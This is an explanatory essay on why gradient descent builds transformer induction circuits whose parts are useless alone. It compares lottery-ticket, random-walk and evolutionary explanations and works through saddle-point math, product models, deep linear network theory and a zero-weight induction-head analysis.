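# Why gradient descent builds circuits whose parts are useless alone: the lottery-ticket, random-walk and evolutionary explanations

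## The puzzle and the three explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does some task well, but nobody specifies how it should do the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, can sometimes work out the method from the weights. When they do, they often find a circuit, which is a set of network parts that together carry out one identifiable computation.

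In some of the best-studied circuits, each part seems to be useless until the others are in place. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it is hard to see why it would build a part that improves nothing by itself. In August 2022, two interpretability researchers, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, set out three possible explanations. First, useful fragments of the circuit may be there by luck before training starts. Second, noise during training may produce a half-built circuit by chance. Third, training may build one part because it serves some simpler purpose, then add the rest later.

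### Training by small steps

Training needs a number that measures the network's error, called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is about 4.6, and if it gave 0.5, the loss is about 0.7.

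Gradient descent lowers the loss *L* by calculus. For each weight *w*, the training program computes the derivative ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss changes when *w* changes slightly and every other weight stays put. It then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The gradient is the full list of derivatives. It describes only tiny changes from the present weights, and each derivative measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. A coordinated change to a thousand weights might halve the loss, but if all their derivatives are zero, gradient descent does not change them.

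Chance affects gradient descent in two ways. The weights' starting values, called the initialisation, are usually small random numbers. Each training step then normally computes the gradient on a small random sample of the data, because using all the data would take too much computation. The step therefore follows the population gradient (the gradient averaged over the whole data distribution) plus sampling noise that averages to zero. This noisy version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

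### Attention heads and the residual stream

The circuit at the centre of the puzzle occurs in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in its input. The vector initially describes the token and, in many models, its position. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while each attention head typically works with 64 or 128, so different heads can write to different parts of the stream without much interference.

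Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. At position *i* a head computes a query vector q_i from the residual stream, and at each position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The dot product of query and key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1, and the head forms the weighted average

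r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

and adds it, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at position *i*. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, and values settle what information moves. Elhage and colleagues make much of the fact that these two jobs are separable.

In an untrained head with small random weights, all the scores are close to zero. Softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so A_ij is roughly 1/i for every earlier position. Even before training, the head therefore writes a blurred average of everything that has come so far.

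### The anatomy of an induction circuit

An induction circuit continues repeated text. If A B has occurred and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda gives the example of a text in which "Bond" has followed "James". At the next "James", the circuit raises the probability of "Bond". This can improve predictions a lot, since most next tokens are hard to guess and repeated passages are an exception. Nanda points out that if a model can recognise a repeated string of 30 tokens after the first five, it can predict the other 25 or so nearly perfectly.

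The correct continuation of the five tokens A B C D A is B. Predicting it requires two attention heads, one in an earlier layer than the other.

The previous-token head works first. At every position, it puts nearly all its attention weight on the position just before and copies the identity of the token there into a separate part of the current position's stream. The stream at position 2 then holds both the current token, B, and the token before it, A.

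The induction head works in the later layer. At position 5 it forms a query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 represents the preceding token, which is also A. The query and key match, so position 2 gets nearly all the weight. The value there represents position 2's own token, B, which the head writes into the stream at position 5. The network's final step uses it to compute a high probability for B. Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for feeding the output of one head into the keys of another.

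A single layer cannot do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) observes that B and the second A initially share no information, so a query and a key have nothing to match on until an earlier head has copied information about the first A to B.

The previous-token head must match on positions and copy token identities. The induction head must form its query from the current token and its keys from what the other head wrote, then copy so that reading B raises the probability of B. Despite these requirements, Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small two-layer transformers. They confirmed that the heads still worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows which don't help. Heads in real models often follow the five-token example only loosely. Nanda mentions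 work at Redwood Research in which induction heads did considerably better when they could match on several recent tokens instead of just one.

Induction circuits also form abruptly. According to Nanda, they form within a short stretch of training, visible as a bump in the loss curve, and they appear in language models of every size that the team at the AI company Anthropic studied, up to about 13 billion parameters. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss is called a phase change. The induction circuit remains the field's standard example. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses it as the case study in its chapters on features, circuits and learning dynamics.

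### No benefit alone, and no gradient

The previous-token head writes the label "preceded by A" into a part of the stream that only the induction head reads. The induction head searches for that label, so neither head is useful without the other. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) states the difficulty in an appendix: "Before either head is present, no gradient encourages the formation of either head." Gradient descent should then never find the circuit. One would expect networks to learn only things that resemble linear regression, a weighted sum in which every weight improves the prediction a little regardless of the others. In an algorithm, however, each step is useful only if the other steps are present.

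This argument contains two claims, and the case for each is different. The first is that the parts have no benefit alone, so adding a finished previous-token head to a network whose other parts are untrained does not lower the loss. That claim compares two whole states of the network. The second is that the gradient is zero at the start of training, which concerns the slope of the loss at a single point.

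Adding a part to a network can greatly reduce the loss even when the gradient towards it starts at zero. Nanda gives a one-number example in the AXRP interview, crediting it to the researcher Buck Shlegeris and participants in a training programme. Suppose training has to find a number *x* whose square is as close to 1 as possible, and the loss is (x² − 1)². Moving x from 0 to 1 reduces the loss from 1 to 0. But the derivative, 4x(x² − 1), is zero at x = 0, because 1 and −1 are equally good answers and 0 is midway between them. Mathematicians call such a point stationary. In a network with many weights, it is usually a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction.

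If *x* starts slightly off centre, at 0.0001, the slope is about −0.0004 and grows in proportion to *x*. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies *x* by about 1.04. After some 176 steps *x* has reached 0.1, and the loss has dropped by only 2 per cent, from 1 to 0.98. Around step 220 *x* passes 0.5, and about 30 steps later it is at 0.9, where the loss is below 0.04. A plot of the loss shows a plateau and then a sharp drop, although the same rule applied throughout. A phase change is therefore no evidence that the gradient was ever zero, since a tiny gradient that grows with *x* produces one too.

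The difference between an untrained head and an absent one matters a great deal in the induction circuit. Suppose A stands at positions 10 and 20 of a text, B at position 11, and all the other tokens are different. An untrained first-layer head writes into each position the average of the tokens so far. The share of A in that average is zero at positions 1 to 9, 1/11 at position 11, 1/12 at position 12, and keeps shrinking until A appears again. A second-layer head that matched the query "A" against those averages would put slightly more weight on B than on any other token except A itself. This would be a poor induction head, but if it also copied what it attended to, it would make B slightly more likely, which is enough to produce a gradient.

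This weak output is a partial signal. Where it exists, the gradient is not zero, but the claim that a part gives no benefit alone may still be roughly right, because a finished previous-token head does almost nothing for a network that doesn't use its output. Muşat and colleagues set every weight in a simplified transformer to exactly zero and followed the population gradient from there, and an induction head still formed.

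### Three ways a circuit might start

Nanda and colleagues label their three explanations as speculations. Their paper is mainly about grokking, a network's late and sudden shift from memorising its training examples to solving new ones.

Their lottery-ticket explanation starts from the random initial weights. On this view, each layer of an untrained network is many partial circuit components added together, and the network's output is something like an average over many rough circuits that interfere with each other. Most of these components do nothing to lower the loss, and their gradients average out to zero. A few are useful, and their gradients have a non-zero average, though it is hard to distinguish from the noise. Over many steps, SGD strengthens the useful components and the circuit gradually forms. In the AXRP interview, Nanda restates this in terms of directions in weight space.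 Some directions hold a bit of the previous-token head, others hold a bit of the induction head, and as each grows, it makes the other more effective at lowering the loss. If so, inserting a finished induction head at the start of training should make the previous-token head form easily, and vice versa.

In the random-walk explanation, the network drifts until it happens upon half-formed previous-token and induction heads that fit together somewhat. This partial circuit already lowers the loss, and gradient descent completes it.

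The evolutionary explanation borrows from biology. In the human eye, a lens is useless without something behind it to detect light. The usual explanation is that a light-detecting membrane evolved first because it was useful by itself, and the lens evolved later. Similarly, a network might first learn a previous-token head because knowing the previous token helps predict the next one in ordinary language, and later build an induction head on top of it.

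Nanda and colleagues find the evolutionary explanation natural but incomplete, because induction circuits also form on sequences of random tokens with one stretch repeated, where the previous token carries no information about the next. They think a random walk is unlikely to suffice, because an induction circuit is complicated and occupies a small region in the space of possible weights, and because their measurements on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) showed steady hidden progress well before the visible jump. They therefore consider lottery tickets the best explanation, but suspect that all three contribute. For example, a first-layer head with uniform attention might drift by chance into slightly favouring the previous token, which would give the induction head a better signal to build on.

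The arguments behind this ranking vary in strength. The one against the evolutionary explanation shows only that a simpler use for the previous-token head is not *necessary*. Such a use might still help when it is available, and there are plenty in natural language. An early reader also suggested that even on the random tokens, the network might have some other incentive to form the head that nobody had thought of. The argument against the random walk is based on the wrong target, or at least one that is too small. The walk only has to reach something crude enough to be common and good enough for gradient descent to improve, rather than a finished circuit.

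The label "lottery ticket" was not a careful choice either. It comes from experiments on pruned networks, and the essay *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* separates what those experiments tested from a stronger conjecture they did not test, that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". Nanda's explanation relies on the conjecture. When the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, objected that the original paper had shown something much weaker, Nanda replied that he had done the first version of the grokking work before reading the paper properly. The ranking is best taken as an informed guess from 2022 and 2023, before anyone had done most of the relevant experiments. Nanda's list of open problems on training dynamics still includes how much of a network's path is "directed vs a random walk".

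### Where the help comes from

Another early reader of the 2022 version could not see how the lottery-ticket and random-walk explanations differ. In both, weak versions of all the parts arise by chance, and the gradients then accelerate. Nanda agreed that the two are hard to tell apart, because a winning ticket at initialisation looks much like one that the network reaches by chance within the first 200 steps.

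The three explanations may well describe training runs that look the same, but they differ on what helps the circuit form. In the lottery-ticket explanation, the help comes from the initial weights, so someone who knew them exactly could in principle predict which parts would grow. In the random-walk explanation, it comes from noise during training, so two runs from identical weights could go different ways. In the evolutionary explanation, it comes from the task, which rewards some simpler part before the circuit exists. An experimenter can interfere with each source separately by drawing new initial weights, by training on the population gradient (or on the full data set at every step) to remove sampling noise, or by changing the data or the loss so that the simpler parts are no longer rewarded.

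| Account | New initial draw | No noise during training | No reward for simpler parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | Large effect: which parts grow, how long the plateau lasts, or whether the circuit forms at all | Little effect | Little effect |
| Random walk | Little effect beyond the usual spread between runs | Circuit forms much later or never | Little effect |
| Evolution | Little effect: the simpler part still comes first | Little effect | Circuit forms much later or never |

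Real experiments are less clear-cut than the table. Removing the reward for a simpler part usually means changing the data, which can make the full circuit harder to learn for unrelated reasons. Noise and the initial weights can also play the same role, since any small push is enough to move a network off an exact saddle point, whether it comes before training or during it. A network that starts exactly at the saddle point and trains without noise will stay there, but this shows only that it needed some push, not that the push had to be a lucky one.

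All three interventions might also have little effect, an outcome that fits none of the rows. The uniform-attention example points toward this outcome. Nanda and colleagues use it to support the lottery-ticket account, but almost any draw of small weights produces near-uniform attention, so getting it takes little luck. If the blurred average alone gives the gradient enough to follow, the circuit can form without a lucky start, helpful noise or a simpler job to begin with. It would still need time, because the gradient is very small at first.

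## A product of two or three numbers, the smallest multi-part circuit

The simplest circuit whose parts depend on each other is a product of two numbers. Suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, its output is *ab*, and the correct output is 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

If *b* is 0, the output is 0 and the loss is ½, whatever the value of *a*. The same holds with *a* and *b* swapped, so neither number reduces the loss while the other is 0. The same is true of the previous-token head and the induction head, but here one can work out the whole course of training on paper.

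### Two factors

The two derivatives are

∂L/∂a = −b(1 − ab)  and  ∂L/∂b = −a(1 − ab)

Each derivative is proportional to the other factor times the remaining error. At a = 1 and b = 0, no small change in *a* lowers the loss, but the derivative for *b* is −1, so gradient descent starts to increase *b* at once. With small steps it ends near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. The parts of this circuit therefore have no benefit alone, but until *ab* reaches 1 there is a gradient to follow unless both factors are exactly zero.

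Now let both factors start at 0.01. The arithmetic is easiest under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its derivative. (With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is about 100 steps.) Factors that start equal stay equal, which makes the loss half that of the earlier one-number example, (a² − 1)², and gives

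da/dt = a(1 − a²)

While *a* is small, the bracket is almost 1 and *a* grows at a rate about equal to its own size, so it grows exponentially, as a ≈ 0.01·eᵗ. Each factor takes 2.3 time units to reach 0.1, and by then the loss has barely moved. The product reaches half its final value after about 4.6 units, which is the natural logarithm of 100. The product's rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes only 2.2 units.

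In the general explanation of a phase change by mutual reinforcement, each part strengthens the gradient on the other, so both grow faster as they get larger. The loss changes little at first because it depends on the product of the parts. When both factors double from 0.01 to 0.02, the output rises by 0.0003, but when they double from 0.5 to 1, it rises by 0.75. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the factors follow a straight line for most of the period in which the loss looks flat.

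### Three factors and more

With a third factor the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and the derivative for *a* is −bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.01, the rate at which each grows is now 0.0001, a hundred times lower than before. While the factors are small, da/dt ≈ a², which has the solution

a ≈ 1/(100 − t)

After 50 time units, each factor has only doubled and the loss has fallen by less than 0.002%. The factors reach 0.1 after about 90 units. The product reaches half its final value at about 99 units and 90% of it at about 100.

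When *k* equal factors start at a small size ε, each factor's early growth rate is a^(k−1), where *a* is its current size. The time before the factors become large is roughly ln(1/ε) if *k* is 2, and roughly ε^(−(k−2))/(k−2) if *k* is 3 or more. The table gives the time until the product reaches one half.

| Number of factors | All start at 0.1 | All start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
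| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 333 | 333,000 |

How steeply the wait grows as the starting values shrink depends on the number of factors that start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove this for networks in which the first *r* layers start at size ε and the others at ordinary size. The exponent depends on *r*, and the total depth affects only the constants. In the three-number example, if *c* starts at 1 while *a* and *b* start at 0.01, the wait drops from 99 units to under five. If one part has already grown because it had a simpler use, as the evolutionary explanation supposes, the circuit could therefore form much sooner, even though it would have formed anyway. Experiments described later use the same effect by holding some parts of a circuit at their finished values.

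The initial draw also matters more as the number of factors grows. A start ten times larger shortens the wait by 2.3 units with two factors, but it cuts the wait about tenfold with three and a hundredfold with four. The draw can also decide which copy of a circuit forms. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two copies of the three-factor circuit, one with factors starting at 0.011 and the other with factors starting at 0.010. The difference between the two copies' values of 1/a stays at about 9 throughout training. When the first copy's factors are near 1, the second copy's are still near 0.1, so the first supplies about 99.9 per cent of the output. With two factors per copy, the same 10 per cent head start splits the output roughly 55 to 45. A small advantage at initialisation can thus determine which copy dominates, as in the lottery-ticket explanation, although either copy alone would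 have formed eventually.

### The shape of the saddle

The difference between two factors and three comes from the shape of the loss near zero. Multiplying out the two-factor loss gives ½ − ab plus a much smaller term. The loss falls as ½ − a² along the line a = b and rises as ½ + a² along the line a = −b, so the surface has a saddle at zero. Jin, Ge and colleagues call a saddle strict if the surface curves downwards in at least one direction (*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, 2017). Near a strict saddle, the slope along that direction grows in proportion to the distance from the saddle, so gradient descent increases that distance exponentially.

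When three factors are all near zero, the loss is about ½ − abc, which has no curvature at the origin. If the factors are equal, the loss falls below ½ by only the cube of their size, and the slope is proportional to the square. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes how this generalizes to networks of *L* layers. The saddle at the origin is strict when *L* is 2, but when *L* is larger, all derivatives up to order *L* − 1 vanish there. The escape times in the paper have the same form as those above, logarithmic in the initial size for two layers and a power of it for more.

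### A start that leads into the saddle

If *a* = 0.01 and *b* = −0.01, the product is slightly negative. Shrinking both factors corrects this fastest, so under gradient flow *a* falls towards zero roughly as 0.01·e⁻ᵗ while *b* rises towards it. The loss drops from 0.5001 towards 0.5 as the weights converge to the saddle along the only line that leads straight into it.

The risk of getting stuck is easier to judge from the sum and difference of the factors. Near zero, a + b grows as eᵗ and a − b shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. In the unlucky start, a + b is exactly zero, so it stays zero. Once the weights are at the saddle, adding one millionth to *a* is enough for them to escape, and the product reaches half its final value about 14.5 time units later. Subtracting one millionth works just as well, and training then ends at a = b = −1, which gives the same output.

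An exact tie between the factors is very unlikely in a random start, and a near-tie adds little delay. If *a* and *b* are independent draws from a normal distribution, fewer than one start in a thousand has a sum a thousand times smaller than typical, and such a start adds only about seven time units to the wait.

Saddle points can cause much longer delays than this. Earlier work had established that gradient descent from a random start almost always escapes strict saddles eventually, but gave no limit on how long it takes. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function of *d* variables on which the path passes *d* saddles. Gradient descent gets closer to each saddle than to the one before, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor, and the total time grows exponentially with *d*. One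 of their warm-up examples has the same shape as the product loss near zero. In that example, gradient descent takes very long to escape if it starts in an extremely thin band around the line into the saddle, though Du and colleagues point out that nobody would normally choose such a start. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, found that two variables are enough for an exponential delay.

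Small random kicks to the weights remove the problem. Jin and colleagues analysed a version of gradient descent that adds a kick whenever the gradient is small and it hasn't added one recently. They proved that the starting points from which descent gets stuck fill only a thin band around each strict saddle, so a random kick will almost certainly land outside it. The number of steps needed to get past the saddles then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. The kicks reduce the time on Du and colleagues' function from exponential to polynomial in *d*.

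Noise only has to break a tie here, whereas in the random-walk explanation it has to find a half-formed circuit. After a kick of one millionth, the gradient supplies the rest of the growth. With three factors, kicks achieve even less. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues covers only strict saddles, and the origin is no longer one. Even a kick that moved all three factors to 0.001 in a favourable direction would leave a wait of about 1,000 time units.

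Unlike a random kick, the noise in ordinary SGD can leave the weights on the line into the saddle. Suppose a network outputs *abx* for input *x*, and the correct output is *x*. The derivatives of the loss on one example with respect to *a* and *b* are −bx²(1 − ab) and −ax²(1 − ab). The random factor x² changes the length of each step but scales both derivatives equally. If b = −a at the start, it stays so, and this kind of noise can never move the weights off the line. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the noise in networks of any depth. Without errors in the training labels, the noise is zero wherever small changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, including at the origin. In the paper's simulations, SGD learned the same things in the same order as gradient descent, and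 usually took longer.

### Vectors, matrices and attention heads

Real circuit parts are vectors and matrices, and they have to point in the right direction as well as reach the right size. In 2022 Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris studied what this changes. Their simplest task has a target matrix with entries a_i b_j, where **a** and **b** are fixed vectors, and the network has to match it with two learned vectors **x** and **y**. The loss is ½ Σ(a_i b_j − x_i y_j)², and gradient flow gives

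d**x**/dt = (**b**·**y**) **a** − |**y**|² **x**

The first term moves **x** towards its target, with a strength that depends on how well **y** already matches its own target. The second term shrinks **x**. Two random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so at first almost all of **x** and **y** points in useless directions and the shrinking dominates. The loss drops quickly as the useless parts decay, levels off while the useful parts grow without visibly lowering it, and then drops again. When a single vector was learned directly, the loss declined smoothly and exponentially, with no plateau.

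Jermyn and Shlegeris then used targets of higher rank, which are sums of several such products. With 100-dimensional vectors, a target of rank 10 gave a longer plateau, but at rank 100, the maximum, the plateau disappeared. A hundred random vectors span the whole space, so every target direction has a substantial gradient from the start. The products also form at different times, which smooths the total loss. A network can therefore have mutually dependent parts even if its loss curve is smooth.

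Jermyn and Shlegeris also tried a simplified attention head, without the softmax and with an artificial loss. Its four matrices all had to be right together. The gradient on one matrix contains a factor that can have the wrong sign, depending on how the others start. But flipping the signs of any two matrices leaves the head unchanged, so there are many equally good solutions, and one is usually near the starting point. A target of rank 2 again produced a plateau and then a sudden drop in the loss. They concluded that the plateau gets longer as the number of components rises, which agrees with the rule for *k* factors.

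Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size. A rerun of the vector experiments with weight decay showed a longer exponential phase. In the product model, the effect depends heavily on the number of factors. With two factors, a decay rate λ lowers the early growth rate from 1 to 1 − λ, which is a minor reduction if λ is small. With three factors of size *a*, each changes at a rate of about a² − λa, which is negative whenever *a* is smaller than λ. Three factors that start at 0.01 with a decay rate of 0.02 therefore shrink to zero and never form the product. A small random change to the factors won't prevent this, because weight decay has turned the saddle into a local minimum.

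The other feature is Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In every run Jermyn tried with Adam, the loss on the full-rank target had a plateau after all. On the rank-one target, another researcher found that Adam with weight decay seemed only to speed things up. These were a few informal runs, but the product model gives one reason to expect a speed-up. Without noise, Adam's step is about as long as the learning rate, however small the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.001, three factors could grow from 0.01 to 0.8 in roughly 800 steps, while plain gradient descent would need about 100,000. Where sampling noise is much larger than the gradient, Adam divides by the size of the noise instead and loses much of this advantage.

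### Deep linear networks and repeated plateaus

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the equations for two factors in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), before the puzzle about induction circuits arose. They derived them from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another with nothing in between. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns very differently because its weights multiply each other.

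Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength *s* called a singular value. If the initial weights line up with these patterns, each pattern in a two-layer network follows the two-factor equations exactly, with *s* in place of 1 as the target. The time to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/*s*, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network learns strong patterns first. Simulated linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted curves closely. So did a nonlinear network on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected its agreement to depend on the problem.

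If several patterns differ enough in strength, the loss falls in steps. After learning one pattern, the network is near another saddle, and the loss stays almost flat while the next pattern grows. Jacot and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They trained a four-layer linear network to fill in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3, and the loss showed three plateaus. They proved that the path goes from the first saddle to the second, with certainty for up to three layers and with a probability of at least one half for more. They conjectured the rest of the sequence. For two-layer networks, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the initial scale, while the time taken to jump to the next saddle does not depend on ρ.

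All this requires small initial weights. Jacot and colleagues showed that in very wide linear networks with sufficiently large random initial weights, training starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, so the plateaus disappear. Whether a circuit forms abruptly therefore depends partly on how large engineers make the initial weights.

Practical networks are nonlinear, and existing theory covers them only partly. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape in networks whose units output zero for any negative input. Earlier experiments had found repeated plateaus in such networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof covering all of training in deeper networks as an open problem. Rawal and DeWeese's result holds for nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions, but again only for the first escape. They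 tested it on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They fixed one constant using a single starting scale, and the formula then predicted the escape times at other scales well. It also did so under SGD.

Their theorem requires the correct output to have some linear correlation with the input, a condition the product model satisfies automatically. The escape time is inversely proportional to the strength of that correlation. If two features of the task push in opposite directions, the correlation shrinks and escape takes longer. If they cancel exactly, mutual reinforcement, the usual escape mechanism, has no correlation to amplify, and any escape has to come from weaker effects on a different timescale.

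### What a plain product leaves out

A product is zero if any factor is zero, but few real circuits depend so completely on every part. An untrained attention head already gives a partial signal. The circuit may therefore have fewer factors that start near zero than it has matrices. Since each extra small factor can multiply the wait a hundredfold, counting matrices could greatly overestimate the wait. Equal factors also grow at the same rate, whereas the parts of an induction circuit appear in a definite order.

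The target in the product model is also fixed at 1, without noise, and no other part of the network can supply it. In a language model, other parts learn at the same time, and they can reduce the error the circuit would have removed or change the vectors it reads. A weight may also take part in several computations, so its gradient includes terms unrelated to the circuit. These terms can remain nonzero when the circuit's own weights are near zero, and noise from them could move a small factor in a way that the sampling noise in the two-number example cannot.

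## An induction circuit grown from zero weights

In the product model, a factor has no gradient while the other factors are exactly zero. But an attention head with zero weights still returns the average of everything before it. Several researchers have worked out whether that average is enough to start an induction circuit, using artificial tasks where they control what else the circuit's parts could be useful for.

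### Random tokens with one repeated stretch

In 2022 Nanda trained a small transformer on sequences of random tokens in which one randomly chosen stretch occurs twice. In the sequence 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, for example, the repeated stretch is 8 3 1 9. The transformer had only two attention layers, and it had to predict the repeated tokens. Its loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

Nanda and colleagues cite this task as evidence against a purely evolutionary explanation. Knowing that the last token was a 3 helps predict the next one only if the network can also find the earlier 3 and use the token that followed it. A previous-token head therefore has no simpler use in this task, yet the network learned to solve it.

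Nanda inferred that the trained network's heads must work together somehow, but he did not check whether the network contained a standard induction circuit.

The argument also covers only one part of the circuit. An induction head has to copy what it reads into the prediction, and copying is useful on this task even without a previous-token head, because every token in the repeated stretch has already appeared in the context. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the context so far contains 50 different ones, once each. A network that ignores the context can do no better than give every token a probability of 1/1,000, for a loss of 6.9. A head that attends uniformly and makes whatever it reads more likely can spread the probability over the 50 candidates, which lowers the loss to 3.9. With only ten digits as the vocabulary, the gain is much smaller, because most digits will have occurred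 anyway. Copying still helps somewhat, because a digit that has occurred three times is more likely to be the answer than one that has occurred once.

### Pairs of items and labels

Muşat and colleagues studied a similar task in which the effect of the context average can be calculated exactly. Each sequence consists of *N* pairs, an item followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items as a query. The network has to output the query's label. After a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ b₃ a₂, the answer is b₂. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the network can't memorise the pairs. Each position in a pair also carries a random positional vector, and a fixed matrix M converts an item's positional vector into that of its label. A first layer that learns M can find each label's item. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

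They first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on a version of this task with ordinary tokens and found the standard induction circuit in its weights. They then designed a simpler transformer that could still hold this circuit. It computes attention scores with one matrix per layer instead of separate query and key matrices, and it has no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap.

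The simplified transformer has 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of the vectors. The main experiment uses *D* = 32, which gives 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that if all the weights start at zero and follow the population gradient, only 19 independent numbers ever change, because the data distribution is symmetric. No direction in the space of items and labels is special, so rotating all these vectors together leaves the distribution unchanged, and the population gradient has the same symmetry. A square matrix that stays the same under every rotation is a multiple of the identity matrix, so each block of weights that compares or outputs items and labels can only become such a multiple. The blocks that compare positional vectors can also contain a multiple of M, and the remaining blocks stay at zero. Muşat and colleagues call the 19 multipliers pseudo-parameters.

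After training, three of the 19 numbers were much larger than the rest, and together they make up an induction circuit. In the first layer, α makes each label attend to its item, which is the job of the previous-token head. The other two correspond to the induction head's two jobs, matching and copying. In the second layer, β makes the query attend to the label that received information from a matching item, and γ controls how strongly the network outputs that label.

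Muşat and colleagues repeated the training with the other 16 numbers held at zero. The circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so none of the 16 had served as a temporary scaffold for it.

### From the context average to the finished circuit

With only three numbers left, the loss has an exact formula. To get it, Muşat and colleagues assume that all vectors in a sequence have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, that the query always repeats the last item, and that no position attends to itself. Then

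L = γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1

where s = exp(βe^α/(e^α + 2N − 2)). The quantity *s* is the attention that the query pays to the correct label, divided by the attention it pays to any other position. When α and β are zero, *s* is 1, the query attends equally to all 2*N* positions, and the output is γ times the average of all items and labels. The formula then shrinks to

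L = 1 − γ/N + γ²/(2N)

With ten pairs, the loss falls from 1 when γ is 0 to 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, when γ is 1. The average reduces the loss only slightly because the correct label is one of the 20 vectors in it.

In ordinary attention the query also attends to itself, which changes the figure a little. The average covers 21 positions and includes the queried item twice. The average's squared length is (19 + 2²)/21² = 23/441, and its dot product with the correct label is 1/21. The best multiplier is 21/23, which lowers the loss to 1 − 1/23, or about 0.957.

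The slope towards this first improvement starts at 1/*N*, so γ grows immediately. While α and β are small, γ = 1 − e^(−t/N), which passes one half after about 0.7*N* units of time. α and β enter the loss through exponentials, unlike the factors in the product model. Because e⁰ is 1, a layer with zero weights multiplies the signal by a small number instead of by zero.

Once γ has grown, β receives a gradient. With ten pairs, the last item, which the query repeats, makes up 1/19 of the average that the untrained first layer writes at the last label. No other position the query can attend to contains any of that item. A second layer that matches the query against these averages therefore attends slightly more to the correct label, and γ turns that into a slightly better output. The signal is weak because averaging in each layer dilutes it by a factor of about 2*N*. With γ near 1, β starts growing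 at a rate of 1/(2*N*²), or 0.005 per unit of time for ten pairs.

The previous-token part comes last. The gradient on α equals the gradient on β multiplied by β(2N − 2)/(e^α + 2N − 2). While β is zero, the gradient on α is exactly zero, because focusing the first layer's attention on the previous token has no effect if the second layer doesn't use the result. When β is positive, α grows roughly as β²/2. Increasing either one then strengthens the gradient on the other, as with two factors of a product.

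Muşat and colleagues say a number has emerged when it first reaches one half. They prove that for large *N*, γ emerges first, then β and then α. γ takes Θ(*N*) time, meaning between two fixed multiples of *N*, while β and α each take Θ(*N*²). Doubling the number of pairs in the context therefore makes learning take about four times as long. Training runs with different numbers of pairs agreed with these predictions. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clusters of the same word, which are common in natural language, may speed up learning by bringing related tokens closer together.

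The circuit is still at an early stage when γ, β and α reach one half. In a numerical solution of the equations for ten pairs, they do so after about 7, 105 and 180 units of time, respectively. At 180 units the loss is still 0.94, because an α of one half only raises the last label's attention to its item from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. The loss falls below one half at around 245 units, during a drop from 0.88 to 0.25 that takes about 11 units. The loss curve therefore shows a small early dip, a plateau of more than 200 units and then a sudden drop.

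### Zero weights, no noise

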